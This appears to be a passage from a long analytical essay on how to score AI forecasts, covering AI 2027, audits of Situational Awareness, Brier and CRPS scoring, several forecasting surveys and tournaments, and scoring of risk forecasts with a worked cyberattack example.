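The scenario also has AI speeding up software research 1.9-fold by the end of the year. The best evidence on this is METR's study of Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which is consistent with 2 to the power of 0.8. They judge this speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario,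 after judging it to be behind in February.

Although lower, the 1.7 in November is ahead of the 1.9 in December, probably because 1.9 describes software research alone, while 1.7 describes all progress, part of which comes from buying more compute. If software research and compute had each supplied half of earlier progress, making software research 1.9 times as fast would make total progress only 1.45 times as fast.

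The verdict is fragile, however. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. If AI again accounts for 80%, an acceleration of 1.4 leaves a speed-up of 1.3, less than the scenario predicted. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, largely accepts the result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), and reads it as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the fastest earlier pace. If the central estimate is right, the old scenario did better here than its successor, because in August even the most aggressive version of the team's newer model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November.

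Time horizons, by contrast, were shorter than forecast. The model run that matches the scenario's speed reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80% success by the end of 2026. A newer model by the same team gives about a year on a path set to match the scenario, but that path can't count as the forecast because the team built it after the scenario was published. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons at 50% success of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. If horizons at 80% success are still about five times shorter, they rose from about 12 minutes to 5.4 hours.

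The curve with the 15% rule reaches 120 hours on schedule, so it can stand in for the model run:

| By November 2026 | Doublings since March 2025 | Horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Steepening curve | 8.3 | 62 hours |
| Steady doubling every 4 months | 5.0 | 6.4 hours |
| Actual | 4.8 | 5.4 hours |
| Steady doubling every 7 months | 2.9 | 1.4 hours |

Measured by level, the pace is 4.8 doublings against a predicted 8.3, or about 0.57 of the forecast. Measured by date, it is 0.73, because the curve reaches 5.4 hours after about 14.6 months and the actual rise took 20. The text beside the original graph gave METR's doubling time since 2024 as four months. Extending that trend, the simplest baseline, would have missed by a quarter of a doubling, while the steepening curve missed by three and a half, a factor of about 11. The individual hour figures are approximate, because METR has since changed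 its tasks and the conversion from 50% to 80% is rough. But any steepening in these data is far weaker than predicted.

### Three audits of Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's essay rests more heavily on inputs. It has three drivers of progress: training compute, better algorithms, and "unhobbling", changes such as tool use that let a model apply abilities it already has. Nathan Delisle audited them in June 2025, a year after the essay appeared. For compute, he turned the claim of half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year into a line that starts from GPT-4 in March 2023:

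predicted training compute = 2.1×10²⁵ × 10^(0.5t) FLOP

where t is the number of years since then. He found xAI's Grok 3 about 0.4 OOMs above the line, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 about 0.2 below it, and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth about 0.8 below. The scatter partly reflects the choice of models. A claim about the frontier concerns the largest run, not the average of several companies. By that standard, Grok 4 was about 0.2 OOMs above the line in July 2025. A year later no larger run was known, and the record was about 0.3 OOMs below the line.

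Delisle multiplied cautious estimates of three kinds of algorithmic improvement and got a gain of about 3.5-fold since GPT-4. More optimistic estimates gave tenfold. He spread these gains over 15 months, which gives 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, in line with the essay's forecast of 0.5. But GPT-4 had been out for 27 months, and over that period the gains come to only 0.24 to 0.44 a year, which is below the forecast. A reader also objected that many published optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training) promise large savings, but few developers adopt them. The algorithm estimates therefore support Delisle's overall verdict, that the predicted pace was roughly right, less strongly than he suggests.

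His figure for unhobbling, about 0.56 OOMs a year with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, is hard to use as an input. He derived it from benchmark gains, so using it to explain benchmark results would be circular. He also described his method of converting those gains to OOMs as heuristic.

Jamie Harris covered more of the essay in March 2026, and the two-year scorecard followed a few months later. The three assessments mostly agree about investment. Delisle counted roughly $320 billion of planned spending by four technology companies in 2025, slightly above the essay's path, and the scorecard marks the claim as exceeded. The scorecard also gives a favourable verdict on effective compute, but it cites Delisle, so the two don't count as independent evidence. Harris's analysis and the scorecard both relied on Anthropic's Claude to gather evidence, so they could also share mistakes.

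The assessments differ most over revenue. The essay predicted annual revenue of $10 billion by early 2025, $20 to 40 billion by the end of that year, and $100 billion by mid-2026. Delisle considered the first figure met, because Microsoft reported $13 billion from all its AI products. Harris called revenue the clearest miss, with $60 billion at best against the predicted $100 billion. A reader objected that the gap was less than a factor of two and that it was not yet April. The scorecard gave no verdict on revenue, but described it as behind the forecast however it was counted.

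Part of the disagreement arises because the essay's own numbers conflict. It describes revenue as doubling every six months from $2 billion in February 2024. That rate gives $36 billion in March 2026 and $51 billion in June, only about half of the $100 billion the essay states. Harris's $60 billion was well above what the rate gives but below $100 billion. OpenAI's revenue of about $25 billion, which the scorecard used, was below both. A scorer who finds such a conflict should grade the rate and the level separately, and say whether the total covers one company or several.

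The clearest miss on the scorecard was the claim that freely available models would fade, which was outside the scope of Delisle's audit of numbers. Harris's first version also covered little of the rivalry between the US and China, a central part of the essay, and Harris added a section on it after readers complained. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that eight concrete predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true and eight others had failed, including a voluntary merger of AI labs and trillions of dollars from Congress. An audit limited to the technical claims would have missed most of the failures.

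Dubach calls the essay's accounting of compute unusually well calibrated, but compute is an input. The essay's main claim is about the response to that input, namely that an increase of about five orders of magnitude in effective compute after GPT-4 could be enough for AI to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Even perfectly accurate forecasts of spending, chips and power would not test this claim because, as Delisle said, growth in infrastructure does not guarantee growth in capability.

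### Grading claims without numbers

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of *AI 2027*'s qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace, but many of them deserve little credit. For example, the scenario describes a company training its model to follow a written specification of how it should behave. Lifland and Kokotajlo call this prediction "an easy one" and note that it was already true when they published, so a forecast of no change would also have been right.

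Other claims can be right or wrong depending on how one word is read. The scenario has companies updating their models "frequently". One reader took this to mean retraining every day or week, and would have given the claim a B. The authors replied that continual learning of that kind comes in early 2027 in the story, so "frequently" could not have meant that for 2025. Support for their reading comes from the rest of the text rather than from the sentence itself.

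Sometimes the evidence is weaker than the grade implies. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked the prediction about help with bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their safety levels for biology. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level. The precautions show that the companies were worried, but they don't show that a model could substantially help a terrorist.

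The clearest qualitative miss is in the scenario's section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring compute. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they would probably have heard if this had happened. But a smaller claim in the same section, that Chinese models would be about six months behind, looked roughly right, since one index put the gap at four months. A single grade for the section would not show both results.

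Blind grading can't make a vague sentence precise, but it can stop graders from interpreting it generously because they admire the forecaster. One workable procedure is:

1. Someone who has not checked the outcomes divides the text into single claims and writes down what would count as true, false or unclear for each. Where a claim has a broad and a narrow reading, both go on the list.
2. They remove names and other clues to the source, replacing "OpenBrain", the scenario's fictional company, with "the leading US AI company".
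3. They mix in claims from rival forecasts for the same date, along with some that reverse the original predictions.
4. At least two people grade every claim twice, once as of the publication date and once as of the deadline, using dated evidence. They work separately and publish how often they disagreed.
5. The scorer reports claims that were already true apart from those that predicted a change.

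The last step can change a result a lot. Suppose 15 of 20 claims are true at the deadline, but 10 of those were already true at publication. The hit rate is 75%, yet only five of the ten predicted changes happened. Blinding will be imperfect for a scenario as widely read as *AI 2027*, and AI graders may recognise its text even with the names removed. Writing the criteria first still helps, because it limits how favourably a grader who recognises the source can interpret the claims.

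## Scoring surveys and tournaments that state no inputs

Most recorded AI forecasts come from surveys and tournaments, which give probabilities, dates or ranges without stating the inputs. A scorer can still measure how accurate the forecasts were, and can sometimes work out afterwards which inputs the forecasters had in mind.

### Scoring a probability or a range

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the *Brier score*:

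Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. In 2022, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the forecast scores (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. The tournament's experts gave an 8.6% chance, which scores 0.84. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25.

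The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their lowest (best) score when they state what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 30% chance. Their expected score is 0.21 if they say 30%, 0.30 if they exaggerate to 0%, and 0.25 if they hedge at 50%. A plain hit rate isn't proper, because anyone can raise it by predicting only near-certainties.

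Another weakness is that the Brier score ignores near misses. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI published a solution to one, found by its models, in September 2026. McLau's forecast scores 0.36, the same as if the solution had come fifty years later.

For dates and quantities, a scorer can use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which takes distance into account:

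CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the result will be x or lower. H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual result and 1 otherwise. In effect, the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and lower is better.

If a forecaster thinks a benchmark score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%, the CRPS is 1.7 points when the result is 50% and 16.7 points when the result is 70%. A forecaster who said exactly 50% would get 0 in the first case and 20 in the second, since the CRPS of a single number is its distance from the result. Metaculus set up its analysis so that the CRPS was roughly comparable with the Brier score.

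Many surveys collect only a range. For an 80% range, a proper score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. The width term discourages forecasters from giving ranges that are too wide, and the distance term discourages ranges that are too narrow.

*Calibration* is a separate test of whether events that forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and whether their 80% ranges contain the result about 80% of the time. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) offers a questionnaire to test this, with about 30 questions, half asking for a probability and half for a 90% range. A calibrated person's ranges should contain the answer to 13 or 14 of the roughly 15 range questions. Respondents can ask for a reminder of their answers each January until 2030.

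Results so far suggest that people often make their ranges too narrow. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looks at 16 numerical questions. About eight of the results should have fallen between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecast, but only two did, both on questions about how many papers researchers would publish. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 tries.

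### Why many questions can be one test

AI questions are rarely independent. If a new training method works, scores in mathematics, programming and reading all rise together, and anyone who didn't expect the method misses on all three. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would provide as much information about a forecaster's average error:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

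Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the average correlation between the errors on any two of them. If ρ is 0.3, 16 questions are worth about 2.9 independent ones, and 100 questions are worth only 3.3. Adding questions about the same year and the same models therefore hardly helps, while adding new years and different kinds of outcome helps much more.

Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem either. When 400 people predict one benchmark score, a surprising result makes most of them wrong at once. Their answers show how opinions were distributed, but there is only one result to test them against.

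### Steinhardt's contest

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid superforecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the top scores in June 2022 on two benchmarks, MATH, a set of high school competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. Planned Obsolescence, a blog co-written by Cotra, gives the results. On MMLU, the forecasters expected the top score to rise from 44% to 57%, and it reached 68%. On MATH, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

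Against a baseline of no change, the MMLU forecast has a skill of 0.54, while the MATH forecast, from a starting score of about 7%, has a skill of only 0.13. Steinhardt himself had predicted an even lower MATH score. These low expectations had some basis, because the researchers who built MATH had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew.

Steinhardt forecast again in 2022, this time for the following summer. The MMLU result was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of his forecast, and the MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st. He had therefore slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the result fell below his median, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents both results as further underestimation. The original superforecasters did underestimate progress again. In *Forecasting AI overview*, Steinhardt reports that Metaculus did better than they did and about as well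 as he did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd the best calibrated, though two closely related benchmarks are too few to establish anyone's calibration.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast alone, then in teams, and could win prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

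| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. On climate technology, the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did, so their smaller error on AI may not mean that they understood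 the technology better.

Over all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or a continued trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat assuming a continued trend. These simple assumptions did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. An average over 38 such questions is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone forecasts AI.

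Few AI experts also answered the tournament's questions about advanced AI: Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts between five and nine. In groups that small, one or two unusual forecasts can move the median a long way.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The 421 volunteers in the AI Digest survey were a very different group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI reported them. Where two starting scores appear, the second includes o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced just as the survey opened.

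| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Skill against no change | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 or 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% or 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 or 0.23 | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 86% |
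| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% or 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 or 0.96 | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 | 58% |

The volunteers did well on benchmarks. Their forecasts were nearly exact on two, too low on two and too high on one. They did worst on revenue, which many expected to double or triple but which grew 4.8-fold from its true level at the end of 2024.

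The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but partly by luck. The median was about 30% below the actual score among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. On SWE-bench, most of the year's rise had already happened by the time of the announcement. Measured from o3's score of 71.7%, the SWE-bench forecast was only a little better than assuming no change.

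SWE-bench Verified is also the clearest exception to the claim that everyone underestimates AI, because forecasters expected higher scores than models reached. They reasoned that companies train hard for this benchmark, that reasoning models are well suited to it, and that scores tend to climb quickly to the ceiling once they start rising. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and isn't sure why scores stopped at 81%. Faulty problems don't seem to be the reason, since 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI has run, though no single model solved that many. The volunteers also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, about three times the real share.

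For the seven questions with ranges, including the one on public concern, about 77% of the ranges contained the result. This suggests good calibration, but the evidence is limited to seven outcomes from one year, and the benchmark results among them tend to move together.

Volunteers who expected AI to outperform people at everything by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were about as accurate. Those who gave later dates had a slightly better average score, but the difference could easily be chance. The survey therefore doesn't show which group to trust about 2030.

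### AI Impacts' milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI being able to do each of 32 tasks. Levermore (2023) scored the answers six and a half years later. He judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones, against about nine expected, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been 0.27 if the researchers had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times closer. He concluded that they had done fairly well.

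The researchers' detailed answers scored hardly better than their own average would have. Their answers implied nine expected milestones out of 32, an average chance of 28%, and giving every task that chance would have scored 0.22. This is partly because Levermore rounded probabilities down to the nearest one given. As a result, he scored six milestones at 10% that had already happened, including writing simple Python programs and transcribing speech. These six account for about 70% of the total penalty.

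One disputed verdict can affect the score as much as the method does. In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI could not yet earn high marks for a high school history essay. Asterisk counted that milestone as reached in 2023. Changing this verdict raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Asterisk compared dates instead of probabilities and found that the 2016 researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 with a mostly new group. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 group expected this in 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT met five more milestones that the group had expected to take four to ten years.

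Asterisk's explanation is that many researchers predict a reasonable-sounding wait, such as five or ten years, whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the median predicted date moved three years later, half of the six years it would have moved if the predicted wait had stayed the same. If Asterisk's explanation is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky that the moderately hard tasks really were five to ten years away.

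Their furthest forecasts have since proved badly wrong, too. In 2016 the median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. AI did it by 2026. Levermore and Asterisk couldn't count this milestone in 2023 because it was still open, so the apparent lack of bias in 2016 held only for the forecasts that had come due. In games and robotics, some forecast dates were too early. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2022, but neither had happened when Asterisk checked.

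Question wording is another source of error. When AI Impacts asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years away. When it asked for the probability of this happening within ten years, the median was 27.5%. A scorer should grade both versions where they exist, because the difference between them comes from the wording.

### Metaculus and the latest forecasts

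Open Philanthropy checked the crowd's forecasts for bias on the 69 questions from its Metaculus tournament that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low. But they were too low on benchmarks, too high on computing hardware and the number of new papers, and slightly too high on economic indicators.

The study used a logarithmic score, which is positive when a forecast puts more probability near the true value than an even spread over all possible values would. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, but the average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Metaculus reviewed all its AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical, and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. It also objected that a widely quoted Brier score of 0.237, barely better than answering 50% every time, came from a small subset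 of the questions.

Most of those questions resolved before or just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Todd's October 2026 review covers the following period, in which underestimation was more common. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published its solution to one about 28 years before that. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

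Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts. The top score was already 40% at the end of 2025. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that date. Most panellists expected time horizons at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and they reached that length in April. Three of Todd's forecasts were within his ranges and two were far too low.

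The AI Digest volunteers answered months before Todd and were almost exactly right about FrontierMath at the end of 2025. One survey can therefore look accurate and another far too cautious because different people took part. Different deadlines can have the same effect, since FrontierMath's largest gains came in 2026.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also thought in percentage points, even though a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

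Even in this period some forecasts were too high or about right. Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. His own forecast of $225 billion in AI company revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

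### Recovering inputs from written reasons

None of these scores shows whether forecasters misjudged the inputs or the response to them. The most direct evidence is the reasons they wrote down at the time. A scorer can sort these by whether they concern the starting figure, the growth of an input, the response to that input, or how to measure the result.

In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that many people had expected a low score on Cybench because they assumed companies would avoid publishing good results on a hacking benchmark, which was a mistake about measurement rather than about AI. A model can do many OSWorld tasks without looking at the screen. The more cautious forecasts for OSWorld assumed that the tasks require a model to interpret images of the screen, which language models did poorly, so their error was about the response.

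The tournament's teams had to summarise their reasons, some of which concern inputs. According to Hadshar, many people forecast spending on the largest training run by multiplying current costs by a modest factor. Some worked from old computing prices and so predicted future prices higher than those already available. Their error was in the starting figure, as with the outdated revenue total in the AI Digest survey.

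Often a forecast has no input assumptions to recover. Someone who predicts that revenue will triple because it tripled last year has assumed nothing about compute, and a scorer who assigns them an input error is inventing a model they never had. Such a forecast should be scored only on its total error, without splitting out a share for inputs.

### Companion questions

Some surveys, including the Metaculus tournament, asked the same people about both inputs and outcomes. But the tournament's compute questions were not good measures of the compute that developers used to train AI. Some were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. Others were about the price of graphics chips, which had probably jumped because of pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The crowd expected too much computing power and too little progress on benchmarks,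 but because of these problems, that is not good evidence that it greatly underestimated how strongly progress responds to compute.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked better questions. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, compares the answers with Epoch AI's estimates from past trends:

| Input | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
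| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.21–0.65 |

Both groups expected spending to grow far more slowly than it had been growing. They forecast that the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, though nobody outside OpenAI could have known this. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from then on, as Epoch AI estimates, they would have passed $180 million in little more than a year.

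These answers can be used to roughly separate input error from model error. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. That buys about 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP at their own forecast of 7×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or about 1.5×10²⁵ at what GPT-4 seems to have cost per FLOP. GPT-4 used about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, so at either price they expected the largest run to be about the size of a model that already existed. xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, used roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP, 20 to 30 times as much as they expected.

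That gap does not explain the benchmark errors, however. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so the superforecasters were at most about half an order of magnitude too low for those models. They were further off on algorithms. They expected the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years, which is much slower than Epoch AI's later estimate of a threefold improvement every year. From the tournament's close to the end of 2024, that difference adds up to about 0.6 orders of magnitude.

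Together the two errors come to about 1.1 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per order of magnitude, that is about 16 points, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 96% on a benchmark with a typical slope. Wrong inputs could explain a very large error on MATH or MMLU even if the forecasters were right about how scores respond to inputs. If the scorer counts only training compute as the input, most of the same error becomes an error in the forecasters' model of that response. The calculation is also rough because the tournament's question about algorithms was about image recognition.

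GPT-4 provides a direct check on the response because it scored 86.4% on MMLU with about as much compute as the superforecasters expected for 2024. Anyone who expected that much compute and understood what it could do should have forecast at least 86.4%. If the group's median was lower, the shortfall is model error, in the broad sense that includes algorithms. The difference between 86.4% and the final score is input error. This step requires the median forecast, which can't be determined from the probabilities in the earlier table. There is no similar check for the Olympiad, because GPT-4 was nowhere near a gold medal.

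Combining these medians could also describe a model that nobody held, because only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question about inputs, and they may not be the ones who set the median on benchmarks. With individual answers, a scorer could check whether people who expected more compute also expected higher benchmark scores, and by how much. That slope would be the group's implied response of scores to compute. If it were flat, the forecasters probably weren't thinking about compute.

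Hadshar's comparison also shows that inputs may explain little of a disagreement. The Direct Approach is an Epoch AI model similar to Cotra's, except that it estimates the compute requirement from how models improve with scale. It gives a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with Epoch AI's inputs and 53% with the superforecasters' inputs. But when asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75%. Changing the inputs accounts for 23 points of the difference and leaves the other 49 unexplained. For experts, it accounts for 11 points and leaves 49 unexplained.

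Part of the remainder comes from definitions, since the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year, while the model's date is for human-level performance at a transformative task. Some of it may be noise, because the superforecasters also gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, and the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. But much of it probably reflects doubt that so much compute would be enough.

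### Conditional questions

New surveys can avoid this guesswork by asking for the response directly, using conditional questions about how likely an outcome is if something else happens first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the largest training run will exceed some level. If it does, they think AI has a 60% chance of passing a certain test, and if it doesn't, 10%. Their overall forecast is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%.

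If the training run exceeds the level and AI passes the test, the overall forecast has a Brier score of 0.56. The forecast for the case that occurred scores 0.16, so most of the penalty comes from doubting that the training run would exceed the level. Readers could not work this out if the forecaster had given only the 25%.

Only one of the conditions can occur, so the 10% will never be scored. A huge training run might make AI more capable, but companies might also pay for one only because AI is already improving quickly, and the 60% includes both possibilities. To isolate how capability responds to compute, the question also has to specify why compute is high or low, for example by asking what would happen if a chip shortage held it down.

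Organisers have mostly used conditional questions for other purposes. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their long-run views the most. Conditional questions would also work for compute, with each person forecasting a benchmark score under a low, a middle and a high compute path. This triples the number of answers, which is a lot to ask of volunteers.

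AI may remove that burden. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and lists conditional questions first among the abilities researchers still need to test. If AI does well on them, an organiser could attach dozens of compute paths to every new question. It can't fill the gaps in old surveys, though, because a model can only guess what people assumed in 2022.

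## Scoring forecasts of risk

Many people forecast harm from AI as well as capability. Forecasts of harm are harder to score because the worst harms happen at most once, and people who hear a warning may prevent the harm. Some forecasters instead predict when AI will reach official danger levels, but AI companies usually decide when their own systems have reached one.

### Events that happen at most once

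Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of a huge human-caused epidemic in a given year and another gives 1.5%. If no epidemic comes, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225, both almost perfect. A year without an epidemic favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.012 (0.997 / 0.985), so it would take about 190 such years to favour it by ten to one. With extinction, only people who gave low probabilities can be seen to score well, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

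Actuaries can check a model of flood risk against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that AI risk models have no comparable records to check against. The catastrophes have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and the models exist so that people don't have to wait for the outcome. The paper suggests testing a model in parts. For example, researchers can run a controlled trial of how much AI helps novices with one step of an attack, then compare the result with the figure in the model. A modeller can also vary each input to see how much the final estimate changes, though this shows only which input would matter most if it were wrong.

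A risk model includes only the scenarios its builders thought of. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. A harm from a scenario the model omits should count against a forecast of total risk, but not against a forecast limited to the scenarios the model includes.

### Precaution as an input

Hansen's Scenario B overstated warming partly because governments later cut CFC production to protect the ozone layer. This counts as an input error, and it would count as one even if governments had made the cuts because of Hansen.

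Safeguards against AI can be treated in the same way. A warning then becomes a projection: with these capabilities and these safeguards, this much harm. For harms that people can count, a simple version is:

incidents = capability × exposure × response

Capability is how much AI can do, and exposure is the share of attacks that safeguards let through. Both are measured relative to their values on the date of the forecast. The response is the number of incidents that follow for each unit of capability that gets through.

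Forecasters have to state in advance which safeguards they assume. Otherwise, whenever a predicted harm doesn't occur, they can say that their warning worked. The scorer also has to measure the safeguards without looking at the harm, for example by recording how quickly organisations install security fixes or how often testers get past a model's refusals. A scorer who infers strong safeguards from a lack of attacks will always find that safeguards explain the lack of attacks. The same circularity affects estimates of algorithmic progress.

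Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published forecasts that come close to this form. In January 2024, its *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI over the next two years. In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* added an assumption about safeguards. "Assuming a lag, or no change" in defences, it said there was a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The agency ties such phrases to ranges of probability, so a scorer can turn them into numbers. But it didn't define a lag, so people could later disagree about whether the condition had been met.

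### A worked example: cyberattacks

In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

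The other numbers in this example are invented. An agency counts 100 AI-assisted incidents in a year. It expects incidents to rise in proportion to the length of task AI can do and assumes that defences will not change, so it projects 280 for the following year. Task length actually grows 5.9-fold, better defences stop 60% of the attacks that would have got through before, and the agency counts 118 incidents.

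| | Projected | Actual | Projected ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2.8 | 5.9 | 0.47 |
| Exposure | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Response | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Incidents | 280 | 118 | 2.4 |

The agency projected too many incidents even though it underestimated capability by half, because defenders did more than it assumed and attackers made less use of what AI could do. With the actual capability and response but no new defences, there would have been 295 incidents, slightly more than the agency projected. Someone who saw only the totals would call the agency alarmist, but it would be a serious mistake for a government to cut spending on these defences because fewer incidents occurred than projected.

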